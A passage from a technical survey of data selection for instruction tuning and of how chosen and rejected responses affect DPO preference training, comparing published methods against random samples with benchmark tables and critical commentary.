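$$\text{Inf}(x, v) = \sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(v; \theta_i),\, \Gamma(x; \theta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th saved version, $\eta_i$ the learning rate at that point, $\nabla\ell(v;\theta_i)$ the gradient of the loss on the target examples, and $\Gamma(x;\theta_i)$ the candidate's gradient as the optimiser would apply it. The cosine is near 1 when both gradients push the parameters in the same direction. LESS compresses the gradients to save memory, but still has to compute one for each candidate at each saved version.

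RDS, short for representation-based data similarity, compares texts instead of gradients. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, developed a version called RDS+. They run each example through a language model and average its hidden states $h_i$, the numbers the last layer computes at each of the $L$ tokens:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j}$$

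In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens get more weight because their hidden states reflect more of the text. The method then cycles through the target examples, each time adding the candidate whose embedding is closest to that example's, until the set is full.

All these methods choose single demonstrations. Methods for preference pairs also have to consider how the two responses compare.

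### Small fractions that beat the whole pool

In *The Harder the Better*, Shang, Wei and colleagues (2025) filtered Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations down to 5%. They used a reward model to remove four-fifths of the examples, a task-difficulty score to remove half of the rest, and a score based on length and unusualness to remove half of what remained. They then trained three Llama models and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

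| Llama model | Whole pool, 52,000 | Random 2,600 | AlpaGasus, 2,600 | Their selection, 2,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 18.5% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 21.0% |
| 3B | 29.4% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 33.0% |
| 8B | 32.8% | 37.0% | 38.2% | 39.1% |

The selected set beats the whole pool at every size, but so does the random sample. For the 8B model, discarding 95% of Alpaca at random produced two-thirds of the gain. Meta had also already post-trained the 8B model, and the comparison doesn't include its score before the Alpaca training. The smaller sets may have scored higher partly because they changed the model less.

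Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, found the opposite for random samples of the same pool. They trained LLaMA-7B on random samples of 1 to 15% of Alpaca, and GPT-4 always preferred the model trained on the whole pool. It did prefer a model trained on 520 examples they selected using a score for how little a similar worked example helps the model with the task. The starting model may explain why random samples did badly here. LLaMA-7B was only pretrained and still had to learn how to answer requests, so it had more to gain from extra examples than a model that already knew how. The type of test doesn't explain the result, because an LLM judge also preferred models trained on Shang and colleagues' random samples to those trained on the whole pool.

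Han and Huang select the examples that help a model most when placed in its prompt. They report that training on 10% of the examples, selected this way, beats training on the whole pool for Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, two similar pools. These main comparisons include no random sample, but a medical test does, using 30% of the pool. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.0% with their selection, 44.2% with the whole pool and 29.5% with the random sample. The advantage over random sampling is large, though they give only one random result per test. On the medical questions in MMLU, their selection scored 65.3% and the random sample 45.7%, but the whole pool reached 71.3%.

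### Five random draws from large pools

Xia and colleagues compared six selection methods with random sampling on two large pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million mostly generated examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a record of real users talking to ChatGPT. From each pool, they chose 10,000 examples with each method and drew five random samples of the same size. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B on each set and averaged the scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

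| Training examples | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Llama 3, WildChat | Qwen2, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random samples (range) | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| ZIP (least compressible text) | 52.9 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| Whole pool | 57.2 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

No method did significantly better than random selection. The significance test was weak, because it pooled benchmarks with scores ranging from about 30 to over 80, which makes a gain of a point or two hard to detect. A simple count of the 24 results (six methods, two models and two pools) is more informative. Five are above the best of the five random samples, and ten are below the worst. We would expect about four in each group if the methods were no different from chance, so selection helped about as often as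 chance would and did harm more often than chance would.

Xia and colleagues attribute some of the harm to length. IFD chose examples from OpenHermes whose instructions averaged 42 tokens, while a method that chose high-loss examples favoured long responses to simple instructions. When they applied the scores within clusters of similar examples, so that the chosen set covered the whole pool, the high-loss method gained 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.2 with Qwen2. They conclude that diversity matters more than quality. But even with clustering, the high-loss method only came close to the average random sample, which is already diverse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that narrow selection does harm than that adding diversity improves on random sampling.

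Choosing long examples from each cluster worked better. Llama 3 then scored 56.2 when trained on examples from OpenHermes and 55.5 with WildChat, higher than with any of the random samples. Qwen2 showed no clear gain, scoring 58.2 and 58.6. Long examples also contain more text, so 10,000 of them make a larger training set than 10,000 random ones.

Xia and colleagues did not test AlpaGasus or DEITA, which are among the strongest candidates, because they considered LLM judges too expensive for pools of this size. They gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target, in effect using a method built for specific tasks to find typical data.

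### Changes of dataset and budget, and the cost of selection

Diddee and Ippolito tested AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and a rule that takes the longest responses. They trained LLaMA-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four pools: Alpaca, part of FLAN (a collection of converted academic tasks), Dolly (written by Databricks employees) and Evol-Instruct (prompts that ChatGPT made more complex).

On AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random samples consistently, and its lead shrank as the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. The ranking of the other methods changed with the pool and the budget. On Dolly, IFD was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a developer who relied on the smaller test would have picked the worst one for the larger budget. This reversal could easily be noise, because Dolly contains only 15,000 examples and any two sets of 10,000 share at least a third of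 the pool.

The results also depended on the benchmark. Random samples came last on MMLU but were competitive on an average of several similar tests. At the largest budget, models that did better on AlpacaEval tended to do worse on IFEval, although both are meant to measure how well a model follows instructions. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which response follows an instruction, training on the whole pool beat every subset, selected or random.

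They also drew random samples from what was left of each pool after removing every example that any method had chosen. These samples usually did worse than all the other sets, so the methods do seem to find useful examples, although an ordinary random sample contains enough of them to do nearly as well.

Diddee and Ippolito then compared what each method would cost, on rented hardware or through a paid model, with the cost of training on all the data.

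| Pool | Examples | AlpaGasus | DEITA | IFD | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 | $4 | $10 | $32 | $5 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | $13 | $34 | $111 | $16 |
| FLAN (part) | 88,000 | $21 | $57 | $188 | $29 |
| Evol-Instruct | 196,000 | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

On all four pools, selecting data with IFD takes more compute than the training it is meant to save. The same is true of DEITA on three of them. A developer who wants to reduce compute has no reason to use either method here. The methods would be more worthwhile if a small model could score the data for a much larger one, or if a team reused the selected data many times.

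### Selection for known tasks

The clearest success for selection comes from Ivison and colleagues. Their main pool held 5.8 million examples from the datasets behind Tülu 2, an open post-trained model. They chose data for seven benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, AlpacaEval and SQuAD, which tests finding answers in a passage. Each benchmark supplied target examples that were not part of the test, from 8 for GSM8K to 500 for SQuAD. In the table, the first two columns are averages over separate Llama 2 7B models, one for each benchmark, and the last column is for a single model trained for all seven. The random samples take equal numbers from each source where possible.

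| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive to run | Not tested |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

RDS+ did better when it selected from a larger pool, which contains more good examples. IFD and the high-loss method did worse, probably because a larger pool also contains more strange examples with extreme scores. RDS+ also beat Tülu 2's hand-built mixture, which scored 49.5.

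More than half of its advantage over the random sample in the last column comes from GSM8K, where it scored 35.2 against 21.8. It scored slightly lower than the random sample on MMLU and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The gain is therefore large where the pool contains a lot of relevant material that a random sample would mostly miss, such as worked mathematics, and small elsewhere. The random results are averages of three runs and the others are single runs, but a 13-point gap on GSM8K is unlikely to be chance.

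RDS+ has to process the whole pool before training starts. Ivison and colleagues estimate that this takes as much computation as training on another third of the pool, or about 1.9 million examples. This is a poor use of computation for a developer who wants only 10,000 examples. Training on that many takes half an hour on one H100, a high-end chip, while scoring a similar pool of 4.8 million examples took 87 hours of H100 time. The scoring computation is fixed, so it matters less for larger sets. When selecting about 326,000 examples or more, RDS+ beat random sampling even when the random sample was large enough to use the same total computation. With over a million selected examples, it also beat training on the whole pool.

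Using a smaller model for scoring reduces the compute needed. Ivison and colleagues used different models to select data from a pool of 100,000 examples for eight other models with up to 70 billion parameters. The trained models averaged 61.9 with data selected by a 1.5B model and 63.0 with data selected by Llama 2 7B. Selecting with models larger than Llama 2 7B did not improve the results.

### Response ratio

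If length explains part of what selection methods do, a fair comparison should hold the amount of text fixed. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, ranked examples by four simple measures and cut each ranking into three bins with about the same total tokens. The measures were total length, the rarity of the words in the response, how similar the prompt and response were in meaning, and the response ratio (response tokens divided by prompt tokens). They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama 3.1 8B on each bin, using data from FLAN and from Natural Instructions, another collection of academic tasks.

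The response ratio was the best predictor. Models trained on its top bin consistently predicted held-out responses better than those trained on the other two. Similarity in meaning also seemed useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle similarity bin did best. Necula and colleagues found that this bin contained 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios. When they removed those examples and sorted again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest similarity instead hardly changed the results for response ratio, so the ratio seems to be the more basic measure.

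A likely reason is that in SFT the model learns mainly from response tokens, while the bins are matched on total tokens, prompts included. In FLAN, the median example in the top bin has 24.5 response tokens and 44 prompt tokens. In the other bins, the medians are 3 response tokens and 113.5 prompt tokens. Judging by these figures, about a third of the text in the top bin is responses, compared with less than 3% elsewhere. The top bin therefore probably gives the model over ten times as much to learn from for the same number of tokens. This is useful to a developer who pays for every token processed, but it doesn't show that longer answers are better.

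The evidence on answer quality is weaker. An LLM judge's scores barely separated the bins, and each result comes from one run on a tenth of the data. Held-out prediction is also a doubtful substitute for answer quality, since Zhou and colleagues found no link between the two when they trained LIMA. The experiment also didn't include a random sample, so it shows which measure best predicts usefulness but not how much a developer would gain by selecting on it.

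### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the pools. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, a random 5% of Alpaca beat the full dataset, but that result depends mostly on Alpaca and the model trained on it. On OpenHermes, the whole pool beat every set of 10,000 that Xia and colleagues tried, including the long examples. A claim that 5% of the data is enough may therefore fail on a cleaner or more varied pool.

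Results also vary from one random sample to another. Llama 3 models trained on Xia and colleagues' five random samples of OpenHermes differed by up to 2.4 points in average score and by almost seven points on the code test. A paper that compares its method with a single random sample could therefore report a gain of two points for a method that is no better than random selection.

Many of the favourable results also rest on a judge's opinion of chat answers. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment with 326,000 examples, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval and RDS+ scored 45.6, so IFD would have looked like the better method if this had been the only test. On SQuAD, the same IFD model scored 17.0, while a model trained on the random sample scored 87.9. SQuAD compares the words of a response with a short correct answer, so the IFD model may have included many of the correct answers in long replies.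 It would still be a poor choice for anyone who needs short answers.

The most important difference between the methods is whether they select for a target. IFD and AlpaGasus must estimate how useful an example is for any purpose, which is harder than finding examples that resemble a given task, as RDS+ does. LESS beat random sampling when Ivison and colleagues used real targets, but it never exceeded the best random sample when Xia and colleagues used random targets.

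The results of a targeted method depend on how well the target covers what the model will be used for. Ivison and colleagues also ran RDS+ with difficult chat prompts from the Arena Hard benchmark as the only target. On the Tülu 2 pool, this worked nearly as well as using examples from the seven benchmarks, with an average of 50.4. On the newer Tülu 3 pool, with Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged only 67.3, compared with 74.7 for a random sample and 76.1 for RDS+ with the benchmarks' own examples. Its chat score was the highest of all, at 84.5, but it scored 49.4 on a multilingual question-answering test, where the random sample scored 68.8. A developer who can collect examples of every important task has good reason to try RDS+ on a large pool, but a random sample is safer if only chat prompts are available.

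## Experiments on the chosen response, the rejected response and the gap

The best preference pairs might be those with an excellent chosen response, a terrible rejected response or a wide quality gap between the two. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in experiments because improving the chosen response also widens the gap. Two papers from 2025 tried to separate them and reached contrasting conclusions, although both trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most, while Geng and colleagues concluded that two weak responses can improve a stronger model as long as one is clearly better than the other.

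### Five tiers of responses

Pan and colleagues gathered five responses to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. They scored the responses with a reward model and sorted each set of five into tiers from best to worst. They then ran DPO on pairs from different tiers, three times for each combination of tiers. The table gives the UltraFeedback results, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

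| Chosen over rejected | Mean reward scores | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Best over worst | −0.9, −8.5 | 36.5 | 80.4 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| Best over low | −0.9, −4.9 | 34.5 | 80.8 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| Best over medium | −0.9, −4.2 | 34.2 | 80.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
| Best over high | −0.9, −3.2 | 33.6 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
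| High over worst | −3.2, −8.5 | 30.9 | 79.5 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium over worst | −4.2, −8.5 | 26.7 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| Low over worst | −4.9, −8.5 | 25.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 |

Improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score more than worsening the rejected ones. With the worst responses as rejected, replacing low-tier chosen responses with the best ones raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best responses as chosen, replacing high-tier rejected responses with the worst ones raised it from 33.6 to 36.5. The tiers are unevenly spaced, but the difference remains after dividing by the change in reward score. AlpacaEval rose by about 2.7 points for each point of increase in the chosen response's reward, and by about 0.5 for each point of decrease in the rejected response's reward.

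Improving the chosen response also widened the average gap, from 3.6 to 7.6, so those runs alone can't show which change caused the gain. In a more informative comparison, the model trained on best-over-high pairs scored 7.8 points higher than the one trained on low-over-worst pairs, even though its pairs had a smaller gap (2.3 against 3.6).

Pan and colleagues then built six sets from UltraFeedback in which they controlled the gap directly.

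| Mean chosen score | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 78.0 |

Raising the chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 at a gap of about 3.5 added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, and raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 at a gap of about 1.4 added 7.1 points. When only the rejected responses changed, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. The set with the widest gap, 4.51, did worse than a set with a gap of 1.92 and slightly better chosen responses.

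Improving the chosen response seems to matter more than worsening the rejected one on most tests, but the difference is much larger on AlpacaEval than elsewhere. In the UltraFeedback tier runs, GSM8K stayed between 78.6 and 80.8 and MMLU between 61.4 and 64.8. Averaged over the four tests other than AlpacaEval, moving the chosen response from low to best added 2.9 points, and moving the rejected one from high to worst added 2.2. On the Open Assistant prompts, however, the same changes added 2.4 and 0.3 points. Every Open Assistant run also lowered IFEval, from 74.3 to 71–73 when the chosen responses were the best ones and to as little as 66.5 when they were low-tier.

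Pan and colleagues give no reward score for the model's own answers, so we can't directly compare the tiers with its starting level. Another of their experiments suggests that the best tier was well above that level in chat. Plain SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses raised AlpacaEval from 12.7 to 35.8, nearly as high as DPO on best over worst. DPO with rejected responses sampled from the model itself reached 37.6, close to SFT, as their theorem predicts. SFT slightly lowered MMLU, to 61.6, and IFEval, to 74.1, while DPO on best over worst raised them to 64.8 and 77.4. The contrast with poor responses probably helped on these two tests in a way that imitation could not, although the SFT run also used a different learning rate.

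### Pairs at or below the model's own level

Geng and colleagues began with a property they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. They had Llama 3.2 3B write responses with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on them. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings when a prompt asked for bold sections.

| Training data | Headings per response after training |
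|---|---|
| SFT on 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with two or three headings lowered the model's average number of headings toward that range. DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised the average to 81.1. Reversing the pairs cut it to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. The change therefore came from the direction of the difference within each pair, rather than from DPO training itself.

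The resulting model formatted its responses far too heavily, and in one example it put nearly every word in bold. The pairs trained it to use more headings but included no examples of too many. The experiment shows that the chosen responses don't limit what DPO can produce, and that a small difference in style between chosen and rejected responses can grow far beyond anything in the data.

In a test with ordinary responses, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the remaining pairs instead raised the averages to 59.0 and 64.5. Some of these chosen responses may still have been better than what the Llama models would have written, since each was the highest-rated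 of several.

A stricter experiment largely removes that possibility. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chosen responses itself, always taking the most probable token, and Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3. DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain could easily be chance. The 1.1-point difference between the two DPO runs is better evidence, because they used the same responses and differed only in which one of each pair was labelled as chosen.

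### Matching the Tülu 3 preference data

The gains were much larger when Geng and colleagues applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The official Tülu 3 preference data contain responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and grading them with GPT-4o costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen2.5 1.5B, without checking which was better. The developers of Olmo 3 later adopted the same idea. The table compares Geng and colleagues' set with a weaker one, in which Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote the rejected ones, and the average covers 11 benchmarks.

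| Benchmark | Tülu before DPO | Qwen 1.5B itself | Tülu after 1.5B over 0.5B | Qwen 3B itself | Tülu after 3B over 1.5B | Tülu after official data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 66.2 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| MMLU | 66.1 | 59.7 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 44.2 | 72.5 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
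| Average | 57.2 | 45.8 | 59.3 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The averages of 63.4 and 63.0 amount to a tie, especially as the higher figure comes from the best of five random seeds (the Tülu 3 developers also picked their best seed). The tie is still remarkable because GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the official data at 4.44 out of 5 on average, and Qwen 3B's at only 3.98. The recipe also raised the average of another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 after training on that model's official preference data.

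The label "weak" doesn't fit Qwen 3B well, however, because it was level with Tülu on average and ahead on seven of the 11 tests. Those seven accounted for about 85% of the total gain. On MATH, Qwen 3B scored twice as high as Tülu. The clearest exception is IFEval, where Qwen 3B scored 64.0 to Tülu's 71.3, yet training on its responses still raised Tülu's score to 78.6.

The pairs from Qwen 1.5B are a better test of learning from weak responses. Qwen 1.5B scored 11 points below Tülu on average and 10 points below it on GSM8K. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 1.5B's responses to those of the 0.5B model still raised Tülu's score by 3.8 points on GSM8K and 2.1 points on average.

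Chosen responses can be better overall than rejected ones but worse on a particular trait. After DPO on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's, Tülu's average on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pairs taught Tülu to be less resistant, since Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model (57.6 against 71.1). That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO that preferred Llama 3.2 3B's responses to the 1B model's also lowered Tülu's resistance, to 82.0, even though the 3B model resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model. The official data lowered it too, to 79.1. Geng and colleagues also point to the prompts, which all these datasets share, as a possible cause.

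### How wide a gap is enough

Geng and colleagues varied the gap more systematically by using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pairing wrote the chosen response. They trained Tülu on 100,000 prompts for each pairing and had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each Qwen model on a scale of 1 to 5. Tülu's average after training rose with the difference between the two models' mean scores until that difference reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The official Tülu 3 data fit the same curve.

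Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left Tülu worse than before. Their chosen responses were the best available, so a good chosen response is not enough to guarantee improvement. During training on these pairs, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both are much better than anything the trained model writes, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely. A strong rejected response isn't always harmful, though, since training on 32B over 14B did not make Tülu worse than before.

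Next, they compared the best pairing for each model that generated chosen responses. Moving from 1.5B to 3B helped considerably, but larger models added little. This is more surprising because picking the best pairing should have favoured the large models, since the 72B model had six possible partners and the 3B model only two. DPO with chosen responses from Qwen 3B also brought a larger gain than SFT on responses from Qwen 72B. SFT's weaker result is less surprising, since Tülu had already been trained with SFT on strong responses.

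### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how each paper measures performance. Pan and colleagues draw most of their conclusions from AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues plot the mean of 11 tests. Improving the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback tiers raises the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points in total. That gain adds about one point to an 11-test average, which would look like a modest improvement on the curves in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

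The two main runs with Qwen responses support Pan and colleagues. On the 11 tests, Qwen 3B scores 11.7 points higher than Qwen 1.5B, which scores 11.5 points higher than Qwen 0.5B. Switching from pairs that prefer 1.5B over 0.5B to pairs that prefer 3B over 1.5B therefore improves the chosen response while keeping the gap between the generators almost constant. With this switch, Tülu's average gain rose from 2.1 points to 6.2, and its AlpacaEval score from 15.8 to 36.1. Geng and colleagues note that the pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B helped less than their gap would predict, and attribute this to the weakness of those responses. The papers therefore agree that the quality of the chosen responses matters, at least when it is below the trained model's level.

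The studies also seem to agree that widening the gap eventually stops helping, and the narrowest gap that Pan and colleagues tested may already have been past that point. That gap was a reward difference of 1.34, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a 79% chance that a person would prefer the chosen response. GPT-4o's preferences matched the labels at a similar rate, 80.5%, in the Qwen 3B over 1.5B pairs, where widening the gap had already stopped helping. The comparison is rough, because reward models can be badly calibrated and individual gaps can be far from the mean. But if it is close to right, Pan and colleagues tested only gaps so wide that widening them further has little effect.

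The two studies also labelled their pairs differently. Geng and colleagues always chose the larger model's response, but GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's response in about a fifth of their 3B over 1.5B pairs. Such labels become closer to random as the two models become closer in ability, so a wider gap in this study means more reliable labels as well as a larger difference between responses. Pan and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt with a reward model, so even in their narrowest pairs the chosen response was the one the reward model scored higher. A wider gap should help more when it also corrects labels, and should stop helping once most labels are right.

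One result suggests that label errors don't have a large effect, at least on the plateau. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses with GPT-4o, Tülu's average was 62.9, no better than the 63.4 with the original labels. Relabelling the pairs with 72B responses chosen over 32B responses would be more informative, because their labels are probably the least reliable.

The training settings differed too. Pan and colleagues used the ordinary DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$. Geng and colleagues divided each response's log-probability by its length and used a $\beta$ of 5 or 10. For a 700-token response, that is equivalent to an ordinary $\beta$ of about 0.007 or 0.014, roughly a tenth of Pan and colleagues' value, so training on the pairs could move the model further from its starting point. Geng and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ separately for each dataset,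 which may have helped the model learn more from weak pairs, while Pan and colleagues used one setting for all their DPO runs.

Studies still disagree about whether it helps to use chosen responses above the model's own level. Pan and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval score from 30.9 to 36.5 by moving from high-tier to best-tier chosen responses, whereas Geng and colleagues found little benefit from generators stronger than Tülu. Better chosen responses may keep raising scores on judged chat after they stop raising scores on mathematics or knowledge tests. An experimenter could test this by scoring the model's own answers on the same scale as the candidates, then building pairs whose chosen responses fall below, near and above the model's score, with a narrow and a wide gap at each level. Reporting judged chat separately from tests with checkable answers would show whether the effect differs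 between them.

For now, a developer with several responses to each prompt has good reason to use the best one as chosen and any clearly worse one as rejected. Finding the worst response adds little. A developer without access to a stronger model can still expect some benefit from pairing a weak model's responses with a weaker model's, provided the chosen response is usually the better one. If every pair comes from the same two models, the trained model may also learn traits that distinguish those two models without making a response better.

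### Gaps in reasoning

In mathematics, researchers can separate the correctness of the final answer from other aspects of quality. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics to study two kinds of gap. The gap between generators is the difference in ability between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses. The gap within a pair is the difference in quality between its two solutions. A judge model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five scales, including whether each step follows from the one before (step coherence) and whether the arithmetic is right.

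They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia. In their first experiment, s1-7B wrote the chosen solutions and s1-3B the rejected ones. Both are much weaker than Nemotron-8B, scoring 18.5% and 4.8% on AIME 2024 against its 61.0%. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made Nemotron-8B worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO with DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions as chosen and its incorrect ones as rejected. This strongly supports Geng and colleagues, because s1-7B was plainly worse than Nemotron-8B at contest mathematics, the subject of the training data.

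Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected generator and replaced s1-7B with stronger models, up to Nemotron-49B. The mean gap in step coherence grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Scores in mathematics hardly depended on the chosen generator, perhaps because Nemotron-8B was already good at it, but scores on science and coding tests rose, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the wider gap. But because the rejected generator was fixed, the gap widened only when the chosen solutions improved, so the same result would also follow from Pan and colleagues' account.

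To test whether the correctness of the final answer matters, they sampled Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 problems and paired them in four ways: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1% in mathematics before training. Afterwards, it averaged between 71.9% (incorrect over incorrect) and 73.0% (correct over incorrect). Even training it to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones gave a small improvement. On science tests, the four results were within 0.7 points of one another.

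Lee and colleagues infer that much of the useful signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the answer. That doesn't explain why the reversed pairs helped. Solutions with wrong answers usually contain worse reasoning, so preferring them should have made the model reason worse, just as reversing the pairs hurt performance in both of Geng and colleagues' controlled experiments. Something common to all four runs may have produced most of the gain. It could be the choice of checkpoint, since Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing version of each model from just before the loss settled. If they judged performance on the benchmarks themselves, that alone could add a fraction of a point. A run with randomly ordered pairs would show how much of the improvement doesn't depend on the labels.

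Their last experiment selected training pairs by the gap between the two responses. From 16,500 pairs, each with a chosen solution from s1-32B and a rejected one from s1-3B, they kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the largest gap on each scale. The best sets of 1,000 raised accuracy by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics and 2.3 on harder problems. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the harder problems was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently, but at 1,000 pairs, 87% of the pairs it selected were also selected for a sound overall strategy, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two qualities matters.

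The comparison also lacks a random sample of 5,000 pairs, which might match the full set just as well. Random subsets of demonstrations sometimes do. Selection took a lot of work here too, because the judge rated every solution five times.

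## Experiments on where responses come from and how hard pairs are

A developer who wants good chosen responses and clearly worse rejected ones still has to decide which models should write them, which of many samples to reject, and what to do with pairs whose responses are nearly alike. These choices affect one another. For example, sampling both responses from the model being trained targets that model's actual faults, but it also makes them more similar to each other, and DPO can go wrong on similar responses.

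### The model's own responses

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, made an early case for training a model on its own (on-policy) responses, even imperfect ones. Earlier results conflicted on whether this was necessary, so they compared supervised learning, reinforcement learning and contrastive methods such as DPO. They also argued for losses that lower the probability of bad responses. In their analysis, on-policy responses and these losses both make training mode-seeking, meaning the model concentrates probability on a few good responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data.

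One possible reason is that probabilities add up to one, so making a wrong answer less likely raises the total probability of the other responses only by the amount that answer loses. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per response, and it gives a wrong answer of its own 40% of the time and another model's wrong answer 0.1% of the time. Lowering the score of its own wrong answer by 1 cuts that answer's probability to about 20% and moves about 20 points to the remaining responses. Lowering the score of the other model's answer by 1 moves less than a tenth of a point. In a real network, training against the rare answer may also make similar answers less likely, so off-policy pairs can still help, but less directly.

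Pan and colleagues tested how much on-policy data a developer needs. For 10% or 20% of their UltraFeedback prompts, they sampled eight responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model they were about to train, and replaced the rejected response with the one that had the highest reward score. If the new response scored higher than the chosen response, they swapped the two labels.

| Mean chosen score | On-policy pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
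|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0 | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 76.7 | 56.7 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 76.2 | 56.4 |
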